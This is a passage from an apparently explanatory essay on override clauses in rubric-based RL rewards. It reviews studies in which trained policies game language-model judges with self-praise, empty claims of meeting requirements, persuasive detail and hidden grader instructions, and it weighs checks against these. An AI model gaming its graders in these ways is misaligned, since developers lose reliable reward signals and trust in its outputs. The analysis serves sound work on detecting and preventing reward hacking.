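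A capped bonus or an open criterion has the opposite weakness, because it adds one more item to the sum. A policy that finds an easy way to earn those points can use them to offset a critical omission, just as it does with the points for a reminder to drink water.

### Corrections that only lower the score

Several published rewards lower the rubric score based on the whole answer or its most important criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies the weighted sum by a gate *m*, which is either 0 or 1. If an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, *m* is 0 and so is the reward.

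In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) use gentler corrections. Their judge gives the whole answer a support score *U*, for how well the available evidence backs its claims, and a quality score *Q*, the lowest of its marks for relevance, coherence and concision. Both run from 0 to 1, and the rubric part of the reward is

$$R'=\min(R,\,U)\times\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

An answer with *R* = 0.8, *U* = 0.9 and *Q* = 0.5 receives 0.6. With perfect support and quality it would receive at most 0.8, so these terms can never raise B above its 0.5.

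Fan and Yoon have good reason to correct downwards. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 remove the content the criterion required, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave the edited answers 82.0% of the credit it had given the intact ones, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. These judges often credited specific content that was no longer there. An override verdict concerns something much less specific, so a bare yes from such a judge deserves little trust.

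A reward can combine an upward override with a downward gate, but then the order matters. These two formulas look similar:

$$R'=m\,\min(1,\,R+cE)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R'=\min(1,\,mR+cE)$$

The first formula gives zero to an answer that fails an essential criterion, even if the judge grants an exception, while the second still adds the bonus for the exception. If the essential criterion is a sensible walking schedule, the second formula is better, because B may be right to postpone the schedule. If the gate is for serious harm, the first is better, because a brilliant passage should not make up for dangerous advice. A developer can use both gates by applying the ordinary one before the override and the harm gate after it.

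### What a missed criterion is evidence of

Item response theory, a method for analysing examinations, makes the conflict between rubrics and overrides explicit. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat criteria like exam questions that differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong answers from weak ones. If an answer's quality is *z*, it meets criterion *j* with probability

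$$P_j(z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big),\qquad a_j>0$$

Here *b*ⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, *a*ⱼ measures how sharply it separates answers, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A network predicts *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ from the question and the wording of the criterion. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains the answer's pattern of verdicts, given a normal prior on quality. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards.

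Because every *a*ⱼ is positive, better answers are always more likely to meet each criterion, so missing one always lowers the estimate of quality if the other verdicts stay the same. An override contradicts this in some cases by treating an answer as excellent even though it missed criteria. The answer may even have missed them because it was excellent. One example would be an experienced doctor who reaches a diagnosis without asking the routine questions. Another would be answer B, if it leaves out the walking schedule until someone has examined the leg.

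The method can't distinguish B from C because they have the same ten verdicts. If A meets B's five criteria and four more, the method must also rank A above B, whatever difficulty and separation values the network predicts.

The assumption seems reasonable on average, though not strongly supported. Yazdani and colleagues predicted each verdict from the other verdicts on the same answer and scored 65.8%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, so meeting one criterion is some evidence of meeting another. A policy trained with their reward also met a share of the criteria 1.7 percentage points higher than one trained with a weighted sum. But that result covers only the listed criteria, so it can't show what happens to unlisted merits. Yazdani and colleagues limit their method to rubrics whose criteria all indicate one shared quality, and an override is meant for answers that break this condition.

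Combining the two is also difficult in practice because the estimate *z* has no maximum, so a full override to 1 would have no fixed meaning. A developer would have to set the new score relative to the other answers in the group.

### WildBench's permission to look beyond the checklist

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) instruct the judge in *WildBench*, a well-known evaluation, to use a checklist as a guide, but add "do not limit your assessment to the checklist". The evaluation contains 1,024 difficult requests that real users made to chatbots. Each request has its own checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which the researchers assembled from the output of two language models and reviewed by hand.

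This is much looser than an override clause. It doesn't require an exceptional merit, limit the size of the adjustment or require the judge to report going beyond the list. It applies equally to unlisted faults and unlisted merits. In effect, it formally permits the discretion a judge already has informally when giving an overall score.

Across the models Lin and colleagues compared, WildBench scores had a correlation of 0.925 with human preferences when the judge saw the checklists and 0.905 when it did not. They did not test the effect of the sentence that lets the judge look beyond the checklist. A useful further test would remove only that sentence and keep the checklist.

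Despite its name, WildBench's WB-Reward measure compares finished models and does not train them. *WildFeedback* (2024) reused the prompt, also for evaluation. A judge that works well on finished models may fail as a reward, because those models were not trained to maximize its scores.

### One override in a group of eight answers

Under GRPO, the effect of an override depends on the other scores in the group. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to one prompt, with rubric scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.70. The mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.061. The judge then grants an exception to the lowest-scoring answer. The table shows each answer's advantage under a full override to 1.0, under a bonus capped at 0.1, and under a rule that raises the excepted answer to the best score in its group.

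| Rubric score | No override | Full override to 1.0 | Bonus of 0.1 | Raised to the group's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (exception) | −1.63 | +2.48 | −0.26 | +1.34 |
| 0.55 (two answers) | −0.82 | −0.83 | −1.29 | −1.34 |
| 0.60 (two answers) | 0.00 | −0.46 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| 0.65 (two answers) | +0.82 | −0.09 | +0.77 | +0.45 |
| 0.70 | +1.63 | +0.28 | +1.81 | +1.34 |

If the exception is deserved, the first column shows that without an override, training pushes the policy away from its best answer harder than from any other. The full override reverses this and gives the answer an advantage of 2.48, close to the maximum of 2.65 for a group of eight. But it also removes most of the reinforcement for the answer that scored 0.70, and training now pushes the policy slightly away from the two that scored 0.65 instead of toward them. Those three answers may still be good.

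If the exception is false, the same numbers amount to a serious mistake. Training reinforces the weakest answer more strongly than it would have reinforced the best one without the exception, and it barely reinforces the best one.

The bonus has less effect in both cases. A deserving answer still has a negative advantage, so training still discourages it, though much less than before. An undeserving answer also stays below average, and the answer that scored highest before the bonus still ranks first. The bonus would have to exceed 0.114 to give the answer a positive advantage, and 0.2 to put it first.

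Training is also more likely to reinforce false overrides across many prompts. True exceptions tend to have little in common, so learning from one does little for the others. A warning about a swollen calf, for example, doesn't help with a question about headaches. A paragraph that flatters the judge can work in both cases, and each time it wins an override, training makes the model more likely to write it again.

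But capping the bonus does not cap its effect on training. Suppose the eight scores are ten times closer together, running from 0.59 to 0.61, as they might be once a policy has learned most of the rubric. A bonus of 0.1 then raises the lowest answer to 0.69 and gives it an advantage of 2.61, more than the full override gave in the first group. The advantage of the former best answer falls to −0.08. So a bonus that was too small to reward a true exception in the first group can make a false one dominate the update in the second.

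Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as the later variant of GRPO does, would reduce this problem. The overridden answer in the close group would then have an advantage of 0.08, compared with 0.34 for the full override in the first group.

Another way to avoid the problem is to raise the answer's score to the group's best. The overridden answer and the former best then each have an advantage of 1.34, whether the eight scores are far apart or close together. A true exception gets real reinforcement, and a false one can tie with the answer the rubric scores highest but cannot overtake it. The rule therefore limits the damage from each mistake but doesn't make mistakes rarer.

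## Testing the override against persuasive answers

The reward formula limits how much harm one false override can do. The number of false overrides depends on how easily an answer without exceptional merit can trigger one, and on whether training makes such answers more common.

### The argument against an override

The argument that an override opens a new route to reward hacking runs as follows:

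1. To score a criterion, the judge looks for particular content. To grant an override, it only has to find the answer exceptional, which may mean little more than being impressed.
2. Some answers impress the judge without being exceptional.
3. The policy sometimes writes such answers.
4. Each time one of them wins an override, training makes similar answers more likely.

If all this is true, false overrides become more common during training even though the judge never changes.

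The wording of an override partly determines how much it depends on the judge's impression. The draft trigger for the knee question requires correct advice that changes what the person should do next, and an answer's claims about itself don't count. A judge that followed this wording exactly would check for such advice rather than ask whether it was impressed. But it would still have to estimate whether a competent doctor would value the advice more than the criteria the answer missed, and its general impression could easily decide that estimate.

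The claim about reinforcement follows from how GRPO works, except that a weak answer may still score below its group's average if the bonus is capped. The claims about what impresses judges and what policies write need evidence.

### Whether judges reward the appearance of quality

Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate increasingly far-fetched versions of a simple text. The models consistently rated pseudo-literary nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive wording raised the scores language-model judges gave to flawed maths solutions.

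Judges of code have a similar weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that they give too much credit for clean structure, conventional names and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs. In another case from the paper, a judge failed an AI agent for overlooking a punctuation error. A human expert objected that the judge had treated a typo as more important than a three-year commercial lock-in. An override requires the same kind of comparison, because the judge must weigh one important merit against several small omissions.

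None of these tests included an override clause, so they don't measure how often a judge would wrongly grant an override. But they give reason to doubt that a judge will recognise exceptional quality just because it is instructed to.

### Whether people would do better

The draft full override refers the decision to a stronger model or a person, but persuasive answers may fool either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated judges, describes policies that were trained with reasoning judges and produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality.

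*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In one, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI shifted their views 4.6 percentage points further than debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In another, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

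AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, which predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

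The participants were members of the public in live conversations, not doctors with time to check a written answer, so the experiments don't show that an expert reviewer would grant false overrides. But they suggest that a reviewer who reads a long, dense answer without checking its facts is a weak safeguard. They also suggest that self-praise isn't the only risk, since the AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders and a rule against boasting would not have caught it.

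People also disagree about what is exceptional. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the marks that three Korean undergraduates studying Korean language and literature gave to six student essays and 24 essays by language models. The rubric had 16 criteria, two of them for creativity. The model essays averaged 71.8 points out of 100 and the student essays 53.4. Spelling conventions and suitable register, on which the models scored at or near the maximum, accounted for 45% of the gap.

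The students scored highest on creativity of content, with 4.4 points against 0.6 to 2.8 for the four models, and tied with the best model on creativity of expression. So the rubric rewarded polish heavily, and its total hid a quality in which the students may have been better, which is an argument for an override. However, the readers agreed much less about creativity than about the total. For the two creativity criteria and natural phrasing, the agreement coefficient for a single reader was between 0.09 and 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. This coefficient has roughly the same form as λ in the hiring model, and a reader with a λ that low should very rarely depart from the rubric.

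The sample was tiny and the models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1) are now old. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed each essay's source as they scored it. Some of the students' lead in creativity may reflect those guesses.

### Judges that score single criteria can fail too

One objection is that a persuasive answer can fool a judge even without an override. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *OPD Before RL*. They prepared two policies for reinforcement learning on scientific questions. One learned to copy complete answers from a stronger model that had seen the rubric. The other wrote its own answers, and the stronger model guided its choice of each word. Both then trained on rubric rewards from the same judge, Qwen3-32B.

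After 600 steps, a search for references to the rubric and claims of correctness flagged 75.2% of the answers from the policy that had copied complete answers, and 1.7% of the other policy's. One flagged answer contained an introduction to a derivation in statistical physics and a claim to have met the requirements, but no derivation. It received full marks. The other policy's answer to the same question contained formulas and received 0.648.

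Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 for the policy that made the claims and hardly changed for the other policy. The explicit exclusion therefore helped a great deal, at least on answers from a policy that had not trained against it.

However, an override puts more reward on a single, vaguer verdict. Answer C in the knee example lacks the specific content that five criteria require. For it to gain 0.5 through the rubric, the judge would have to wrongly credit all five, while with a full override one mistake is enough. If the judge wrongly credited each missing item 10% of the time and its errors were independent, it would make all five errors in about one in 100,000 answers.

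Yet the errors may not be independent. The physics answer received full marks because one general claim apparently led the judge to mark every criterion as met. Qwen3-32B returned all its verdicts in a single call without explanations. Separate calls might have done better, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

Criteria have one advantage that doesn't depend on independence. A developer can require the judge to quote the content that meets a criterion, and anyone can see whether a quoted formula is the right one. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini this way in their final evaluation and checked its quotations against the answers. An override judge can also quote a passage, but the quotation doesn't settle whether the passage is exceptional.

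Comparisons of checklist rewards with overall-score rewards have given mixed results. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained one policy on checklist verdicts and another on a single yes-or-no verdict about the whole answer. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the checklist policy solved 90.2% of MATH500 problems and 40.0% of a harder set, compared with 88.0% and 39.2% for the other policy. The checklist judges were also much better at recognising requirements that an answer had met, but this finding is about missed credit rather than false credit. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checklist judge that trained better policies than specialised scoring models did, even though those models were more accurate on a standard test. But an overall score beat a weighted sum in the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

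The reply is therefore a convincing argument against a full override but a much weaker one against a small bonus. With a bonus of 0.1, the override adds no more reward than any one of ten equally weighted criteria, although it still depends on a vaguer judgement.

### Training a policy against a known bias

Nobody can directly observe the true quality of an open-ended answer, which makes reward hacking hard to study. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, gets around this by adding a bias of known size. In its training environment, CHERRL, an ordinary judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second judge then adds a bonus if the answer has a chosen feature:

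$$R'=R+\alpha b$$

Here *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. This is the capped-bonus formula without the cap, applied to a case where the judge grants an override for a worthless feature. The rubric score *R* stands in for true quality, so the researchers can see the two parts of the reward diverge.

The researchers tested four features: particular words, a particular format, a tone of warm good wishes, and self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, with one feature in each run. They counted hacking as having begun once the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds, which happened in six of the eight runs.

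| Rewarded feature | Instruction task: hacking began | IFBench score | Health task: hacking began | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| Particular words | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Particular format | Step 301 | 27.3 | Did not begin | – |
| Warm tone | Did not begin | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |

The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and 42.8 on HealthBench. In both tasks, the policy exploited self-praise last, and this did the most damage, lowering the scores to well below their starting values. A trial run of 300 steps would not have revealed any problem.

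Difficulty explains little of the delay, since the untrained policy praised itself 95% of the time when the researchers asked it to. But in the first 60 steps of the instruction task, self-praise was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones (odds ratio 0.53), while the particular words were slightly more common in successful answers (odds ratio 1.09). The researchers suggest that training finds a rewarded feature sooner when it tends to accompany good work, because the two then gain probability together. An override judge that rewards thorough-looking detail might therefore go wrong much earlier than one that rewards boasting.

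Lowering α to 0.3 or raising it to 1.0 barely changed how fast the policy adopted a feature after discovering it, which fits the way GRPO magnifies even a small bonus when a group's rubric scores are close. A larger bonus tended to speed up discovery, so a bonus of 0.1, which is smaller than any the researchers tried, might delay the problem further, but nothing in these results suggests it would prevent it.

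General benchmarks may not reveal the damage. The model that learned self-praise on the instruction task scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model to compare answers, while the model trained without a bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge has some of the same preferences.

The main limitation here is that CHERRL's second judge rewards a feature whenever it detects it. A real override judge might be swayed by self-praise only occasionally, or never. The experiments show how a policy responds to a consistent weakness, but they don't measure how often judges have one.

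The researchers also built an AI agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards at each step, but not the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what shortcut has appeared, counts how often it occurs and estimates when it began. In the two self-praise runs, its best version placed the start of the hacking within 4 and 6 steps of the reference. Its errors across all six hacked runs totalled 120 steps, 82 of them in the format run, where the change was gradual. A simpler monitor that judged fixed samples one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Each log contained only one planted bias, and the agent read it after training had ended, so several weak biases in a live run would be harder to find.

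### Predicting which errors a policy will find

A developer would rather find the weakness before training. Testing the judge alone is not enough, because a policy can exploit an error only if it writes answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=p\times f$$

where *p* is the share of the starting policy's answers that contain a given pattern, and *f* is the share of such wrong answers that the judge accepts.

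The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with whole-number answers, using seven judges across 36 main runs. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer already known to fool some judges. Before the researchers trained it, the model almost never wrote such answers (19 times in 174,760), so they planted them at different rates in the data for an earlier stage of training.

A policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. The researchers then ran six more tests with two planted patterns each, chosen so that exposure predicted the policy would exploit one first and either *p* or *f* alone predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

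A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it on hard problems. Policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, and a judge with 93.3% accuracy in one of three.

For an override, *f* would be the rate at which the judge grants exceptions to undeserving answers with a certain feature. Suppose the audit produced these invented figures:

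| Feature of an undeserving answer | Share of the policy's answers | Override granted | False overrides per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about its own depth | 0.2% | 30% | 6 |
| Many specific but irrelevant facts | 10% | 2% | 20 |

The judge is 15 times more likely to apply the override wrongly in response to claims about depth than in response to irrelevant facts. But irrelevant facts would get the policy more false overrides at the start, so the developer should address irrelevant facts first.

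The audit should also account for how far each override lifts an answer above the rest of its group, since a larger lift has a larger effect. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the judge rejected most answers and an accepted one therefore gained a large advantage. A score that included this advantage predicted exploitation slightly better than exposure alone. A developer could therefore multiply exposure by the average advantage that an overridden answer receives.

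Exposure predicts only what happens first. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily later replaced the original one, so the figures go out of date as the policy changes. The method also has not been tested on persuasive prose. It worked for one small policy trained for 300 steps, on patterns that contained no real mathematics and that a program could easily recognise. An answer like C mixes sound advice with an empty claim, and measuring how often a policy writes such answers would require a fallible judge.

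A policy doesn't always find a weakness. None of Lyu and colleagues' control runs, which had no planted patterns, led to exploitation, and hacking never began in two of the eight CHERRL runs. The starting policy matters a great deal. Mahmoud and colleagues cite an earlier training run in which policies wrote long self-evaluations that fooled rubric judges. In the physics example, the policy may have picked up its claims of compliance from the answers it had copied. A developer can therefore lower the risk by removing self-praise from the data before reinforcement learning starts, but this won't prevent every kind of exploitation. When Wang and colleagues stopped telling the stronger model to maximise the rubric score, their policy learned to earn credit with outlines that lacked the required content.

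### How many overrides would be deserved

Even a judge that is rarely fooled can grant mostly false overrides, because true exceptions are so rare. If *t* is the share of answers that are true exceptions, *d* the share of those that the judge detects, and *f* the share of all other answers that wrongly receive an override, then the share of overrides that are deserved is

$$\frac{td}{td+(1-t)f}$$

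At the audit example's rate of 0.5%, 50 of 10,000 answers are exceptional, and a judge that detects 80% of true exceptions gives an override to 40 of them. The number of false overrides depends on how often the judge also grants one to the other 9,950 answers.

| False override rate | Deserved overrides | False overrides | Share deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 2% | 40 | 199 | 17% |
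| 10% | 40 | 995 | 4% |

With a false override rate of only 2%, five out of six overrides would still go to the wrong answers. For half of the overrides to be deserved, the judge could wrongly override only about one in 250 ordinary answers. Even if the judge caught every true exception, a false override rate of 2% would mean that only 20% of its overrides were deserved.

Current judges have error rates far above 0.4% on ordinary criteria. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a weak judge wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria and 19.8% of those on scientific ones. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing gives 50%. Override verdicts could differ, since a judge told that exceptions are very rare should grant fewer of them, but it would probably also miss more of the justified ones.

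The rate of false overrides also depends on the policy. Suppose a judge wrongly grants an override to 20% of ordinary answers that praise themselves and to 0.2% of those that don't. If 1% of ordinary answers contain self-praise, the overall false rate is 0.4% and half of all overrides are deserved. If training raises that share to 10%, the false rate rises to 2.2% and about 16% of overrides are deserved. If it reaches 50%, fewer than 4% of overrides are deserved. The judge behaves the same way in all three cases, so a judge that passes a test on the starting policy's answers could fail badly a few hundred steps later.

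### A test with matched answers

A developer can measure this weakness by giving the judge pairs of answers that differ only in self-praise. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a similar method that rubric writers use to calibrate each criterion. After the writer and the judge agree on a sample answer, the writer edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, the criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration and the judge flagged "his heart", so the writer had to define alliteration more exactly.

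For an override, the test needs two edits, one to the merit and one to the self-praise. The knee example gives four versions:

| Version | Warning about the calf | Self-praise | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer B | Yes | No | Grant |
| Answer B with self-praise | Yes | Yes | Grant |
| Answer B without the warning | No | No | Refuse |
| Answer B without the warning, with self-praise | No | Yes | Refuse |

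The last version is essentially answer C. If a judge grants an override to both versions with self-praise and refuses it to both versions without, the judge is responding to the self-praise and ignoring the warning.

The developer should start with about 1,000 answers from the policy, each to a different prompt, after experts have confirmed that none has exceptional merit. The developer then makes two edited versions of each answer. One adds a passage of self-praise, and the other adds a neutral passage of the same length that repeats advice already in the answer. Without the neutral version, a judge that merely gives longer answers higher scores would seem to favour self-praise. The self-praise should come from the policy's own outputs where possible, since training could reinforce those phrases.

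The judge should see each version in a separate call, in random order, with the same instructions it will have during training. The test uses only the pairs in which the judge grants an override to one version and not the other. Suppose it grants 3 overrides among the neutral versions and 21 among those with self-praise, and that 2 answers receive one in both. Then 19 answers gained an override when self-praise was added and 1 lost it. If self-praise had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 times in 100,000. Under the earlier assumptions about true exceptions, 57% of overrides would be deserved at the neutral rate, but only 16% would be if the policy came to include self-praise in every answer.

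Showing that a judge is good enough takes more answers than showing that it is bad. To be 95% confident that the false override rate is below 0.4%, a developer would need to test about 750 ordinary answers with self-praise and find no false overrides. With one false override, the developer would need about 1,200 answers.

A random audit finds too few true exceptions to measure how often the judge recognises them, so experts would have to write or collect perhaps 100. If the judge recognised 80 of these, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 71% to 87%. Adding self-praise to the answers should leave the verdicts unchanged. If it raises the detection rate, the judge is relying on the answers' claims to find merits it would otherwise miss.

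The experiments on human persuasion are a reason to repeat the test with accurate but irrelevant facts in place of self-praise. The developer can then count how often each feature appears in a few thousand of the policy's answers and calculate its exposure. If the developer adds an exclusion to the clause because of the result, they have to rerun the whole test. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had won a run, the policy exploited another one, with a delay of only 10 steps in one case and 20 in the other.

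## Checking a claimed exception

A judge that grants five undeserved overrides for every deserved one can still be useful if something checks its overrides before they affect the reward. In the example from the last section, a judge with a 2% false override rate grants 239 overrides among 10,000 answers, and 40 of them are deserved. A check only has to cover those 239 answers, so a developer can put far more effort into each one than into an ordinary verdict. But every check also rejects some deserved overrides, perhaps most often for the unusual answers that the clause exists to reward. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

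### A minimum score and no critical failure

The first check mostly uses verdicts the judge has already given. A developer might allow an override only if the answer meets at least four of the ten criteria and has no critical failure, such as advice that could seriously harm the reader. The minimum stops overrides for answers that contain little except impressive prose. It doesn't stop an override for answer C, which meets five criteria, as many as B.

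The minimum can also exclude an answer that is better than B. Suppose an answer tells the man to have his calf examined today and declines to give a walking plan until a doctor has seen it. That may be the best possible reply, but it would meet only one or two criteria.

Law examiners face a similar problem when a candidate's defensible answer to an early question means that a later question never arises. In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade written legal answers, Nagl (2026) proposes separate paths through the rubric for such cases. Each criterion on a path can be met, missed or "not applicable", and an answer that takes an unforeseen path goes to the examiner. In the knee example, the criteria about distances and rest days would not apply to an answer that postpones the plan for a good reason.

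Separate paths make the total harder to calculate. In Nagl's example, the early question carries four points and the later one six. Keeping the maximum at ten penalises the defensible answer, while reducing it to four gives full marks for much less work. Nagl leaves that choice to the examiner. In training, reducing the maximum could let the policy raise its score by producing reasons to skip difficult criteria. A safer rule would waive the minimum for such an answer and pass it to the next check with its rubric score unchanged. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on alternative paths.

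The rule about critical failures should stop answer C, which ignores a possible blood clot, but only if the judge notices the omission. Nagl cites a Polish study in which a model judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A developer should therefore define critical failures in advance and ask the judge about them in a separate call, although nobody has tested whether this would have caught the Polish errors.

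This rule can also reject B. Staying still after knee surgery is usually harmful, so a rubric might list "tells the man to stop his exercises" as a critical failure. B would then fail because of the advice that makes it exceptional.

### A stated merit and a quoted passage

Next, the judge must name the merit and quote the passage that shows it, and a program confirms that the quotation appears in the answer. This stops overrides for content that isn't there. The check is worthwhile because judges in Fan and Yoon's experiment kept giving credit after the relevant content had been removed.

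*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a scoring system built around this idea. A language model turns a human rubric into a checklist, which stays fixed for every text. The judge scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and cites evidence, and the system checks the citation against a rule for that kind of item. A final statistical step adjusts the results to match the scores that people gave to 200 sample texts.

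The researchers measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS reached 0.71 on student essays. The same model reached 0.46 when asked directly for a score, or 0.54 after a similar statistical adjustment. Most of this advantage did not come from the evidence step, since removing it lowered agreement by only 0.02 to 0.05 across four datasets. The drop exceeded the standard error on only one of them. Quotations make a score easier to audit, but these results don't clearly show that they make it more accurate.

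Nagl explains that a program can confirm that a quoted passage exists, but not that it means what the judge claims or that it deserves the points. A law student, for example, may state a rule only to reject it. Answer C's paragraph about its deeper understanding would pass the program's check because the quoted words are there. Rejecting C requires the draft clause's rule that the merit must be correct advice that changes what the man should do next, and someone has to judge whether the passage contains such advice.

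Some true exceptions have no passage to quote. An answer may be excellent because it leaves out a standard exercise that would be dangerous for the patient, or because it gives each part of the problem the right amount of attention. For omissions, Nagl would accept a written reason instead of a quotation. Hong and colleagues leave to future work criteria that depend on holistic or implicit properties of a text.

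The judge may also misquote a good answer. If it paraphrases B's warning inside quotation marks, the program will find no match. Nagl treats a failed quotation as an error by the grading system, which should lead to a second attempt or a referral, never a deduction. Under the same rule, B would not lose points for the judge's misquotation.

### Removing self-praise

Before any further judge reads the answer, a program or another model can delete the sentences that describe the answer's quality. This leaves Answer B unchanged but reduces Answer C to five ordinary pieces of advice, with nothing to suggest an exception.

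The deletion should also cover instructions addressed to the grader. Nagl cites experiments in which instructions hidden in an answer succeeded in an average of 56.9% of attacks across several rubric-based graders. Telling the judge to ignore claims of correctness helped in the physics example, but deleting them goes further because the override judge never sees them.

However, deletion only works on claims that the deleting model recognises. Training would favour the phrases that model misses, because only those would still increase the policy's reward. Deletion also doesn't help with answers full of accurate but irrelevant facts.

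Some sentences that look like self-description are part of the advice. "I can't tell from a message whether this is a clot" explains why the man needs an examination. "I have left out distances until a doctor has seen your leg" explains a gap in the plan. Deleting such sentences could make B seem to leave half the question unanswered. The developer should therefore keep the original answer for the human reviewer and regularly inspect a sample of what the model removed.

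### A second judge

The override can then require a second judge from a different model family to agree. The second judge should receive the same instructions as the first but not its verdict. Nagl cites evidence that human second markers give grades closer to the first marker's when they have seen the first grade, and a second judge influenced in the same way would add little.

Suppose the second judge has the same error rates as the first, so it recognises 80% of true exceptions and wrongly grants an override to 2% of other answers. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it confirms 32 of the 40 deserved overrides and 4 of the 199 false ones. The share of overrides that are deserved rises from 17% to about 89%, but the second judge rejects eight true exceptions.

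This result depends mostly on the assumption that the two judges make errors independently. Both may favour long answers or confident prose, especially if their developers trained them on similar text. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false overrides, about 100 remain and only 24% of overrides are deserved. For that share to reach 50%, the second judge could repeat no more than 16% of the false overrides.

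A developer can measure this overlap by giving the second judge answers that wrongly won an override from the first. Twenty such answers are too few, because if the second judge repeated ten of the mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 27% to 73%. If it repeated 100 out of 200, the interval would run from 43% to 57%.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specialised second judge, a verifier that decides whether a high score was earned or gamed. One model wrote answers intended to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model scored them out of 10. A third, the verifier, then labelled each answer that scored at least 7 as genuine or exploiting, without seeing the score or knowing how the first model had tried to deceive the second. The three models came from different developers.

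To check the verifier, three people labelled 42 high-scoring answers, some written by the attacker and some ordinary. They judged 19 to be exploiting and 23 to be genuine, by majority vote. The verifier caught 16 of the 19 but wrongly flagged 6 of the 23. Most of those six were borderline cases that were technically correct but looked suspicious in style. A version of answer B that combined the warning with some boasting could be wrongly flagged for the same reason, so the boasting should be removed before the answer goes to a verifier.

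The table applies these error rates to the running example.

| Decision-maker | Deserved overrides | False overrides | Share deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| Second judge with independent errors | 32 | 4 | 89% |
| Second judge that repeats half the false overrides | 32 | 100 | 24% |
| Second judge with the PReMISE verifier's error rates | 30 | 31 | 48% |

The last row is only a rough guide. With 19 exploiting answers, the verifier's miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 40%. That uncertainty alone would put the share of deserved overrides between 27% and 81%. The answers also came from a model told to cheat, and an answer that wins an override by accident may be harder to recognise.

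Roy and colleagues used the verifier to measure how easily answers could exploit a rubric, not to block individual answers. They then rewrote the criteria, adding exclusions and capping the scores of answers with certain faults. The share of attacks that fooled the judge fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between judges barely changed. Because the improvement came from the new wording, it does not show how much a verifier would improve a reward. They also did not use the verifier or the new criteria in reinforcement learning. But the same kinds of edit could make an override clause harder to exploit.

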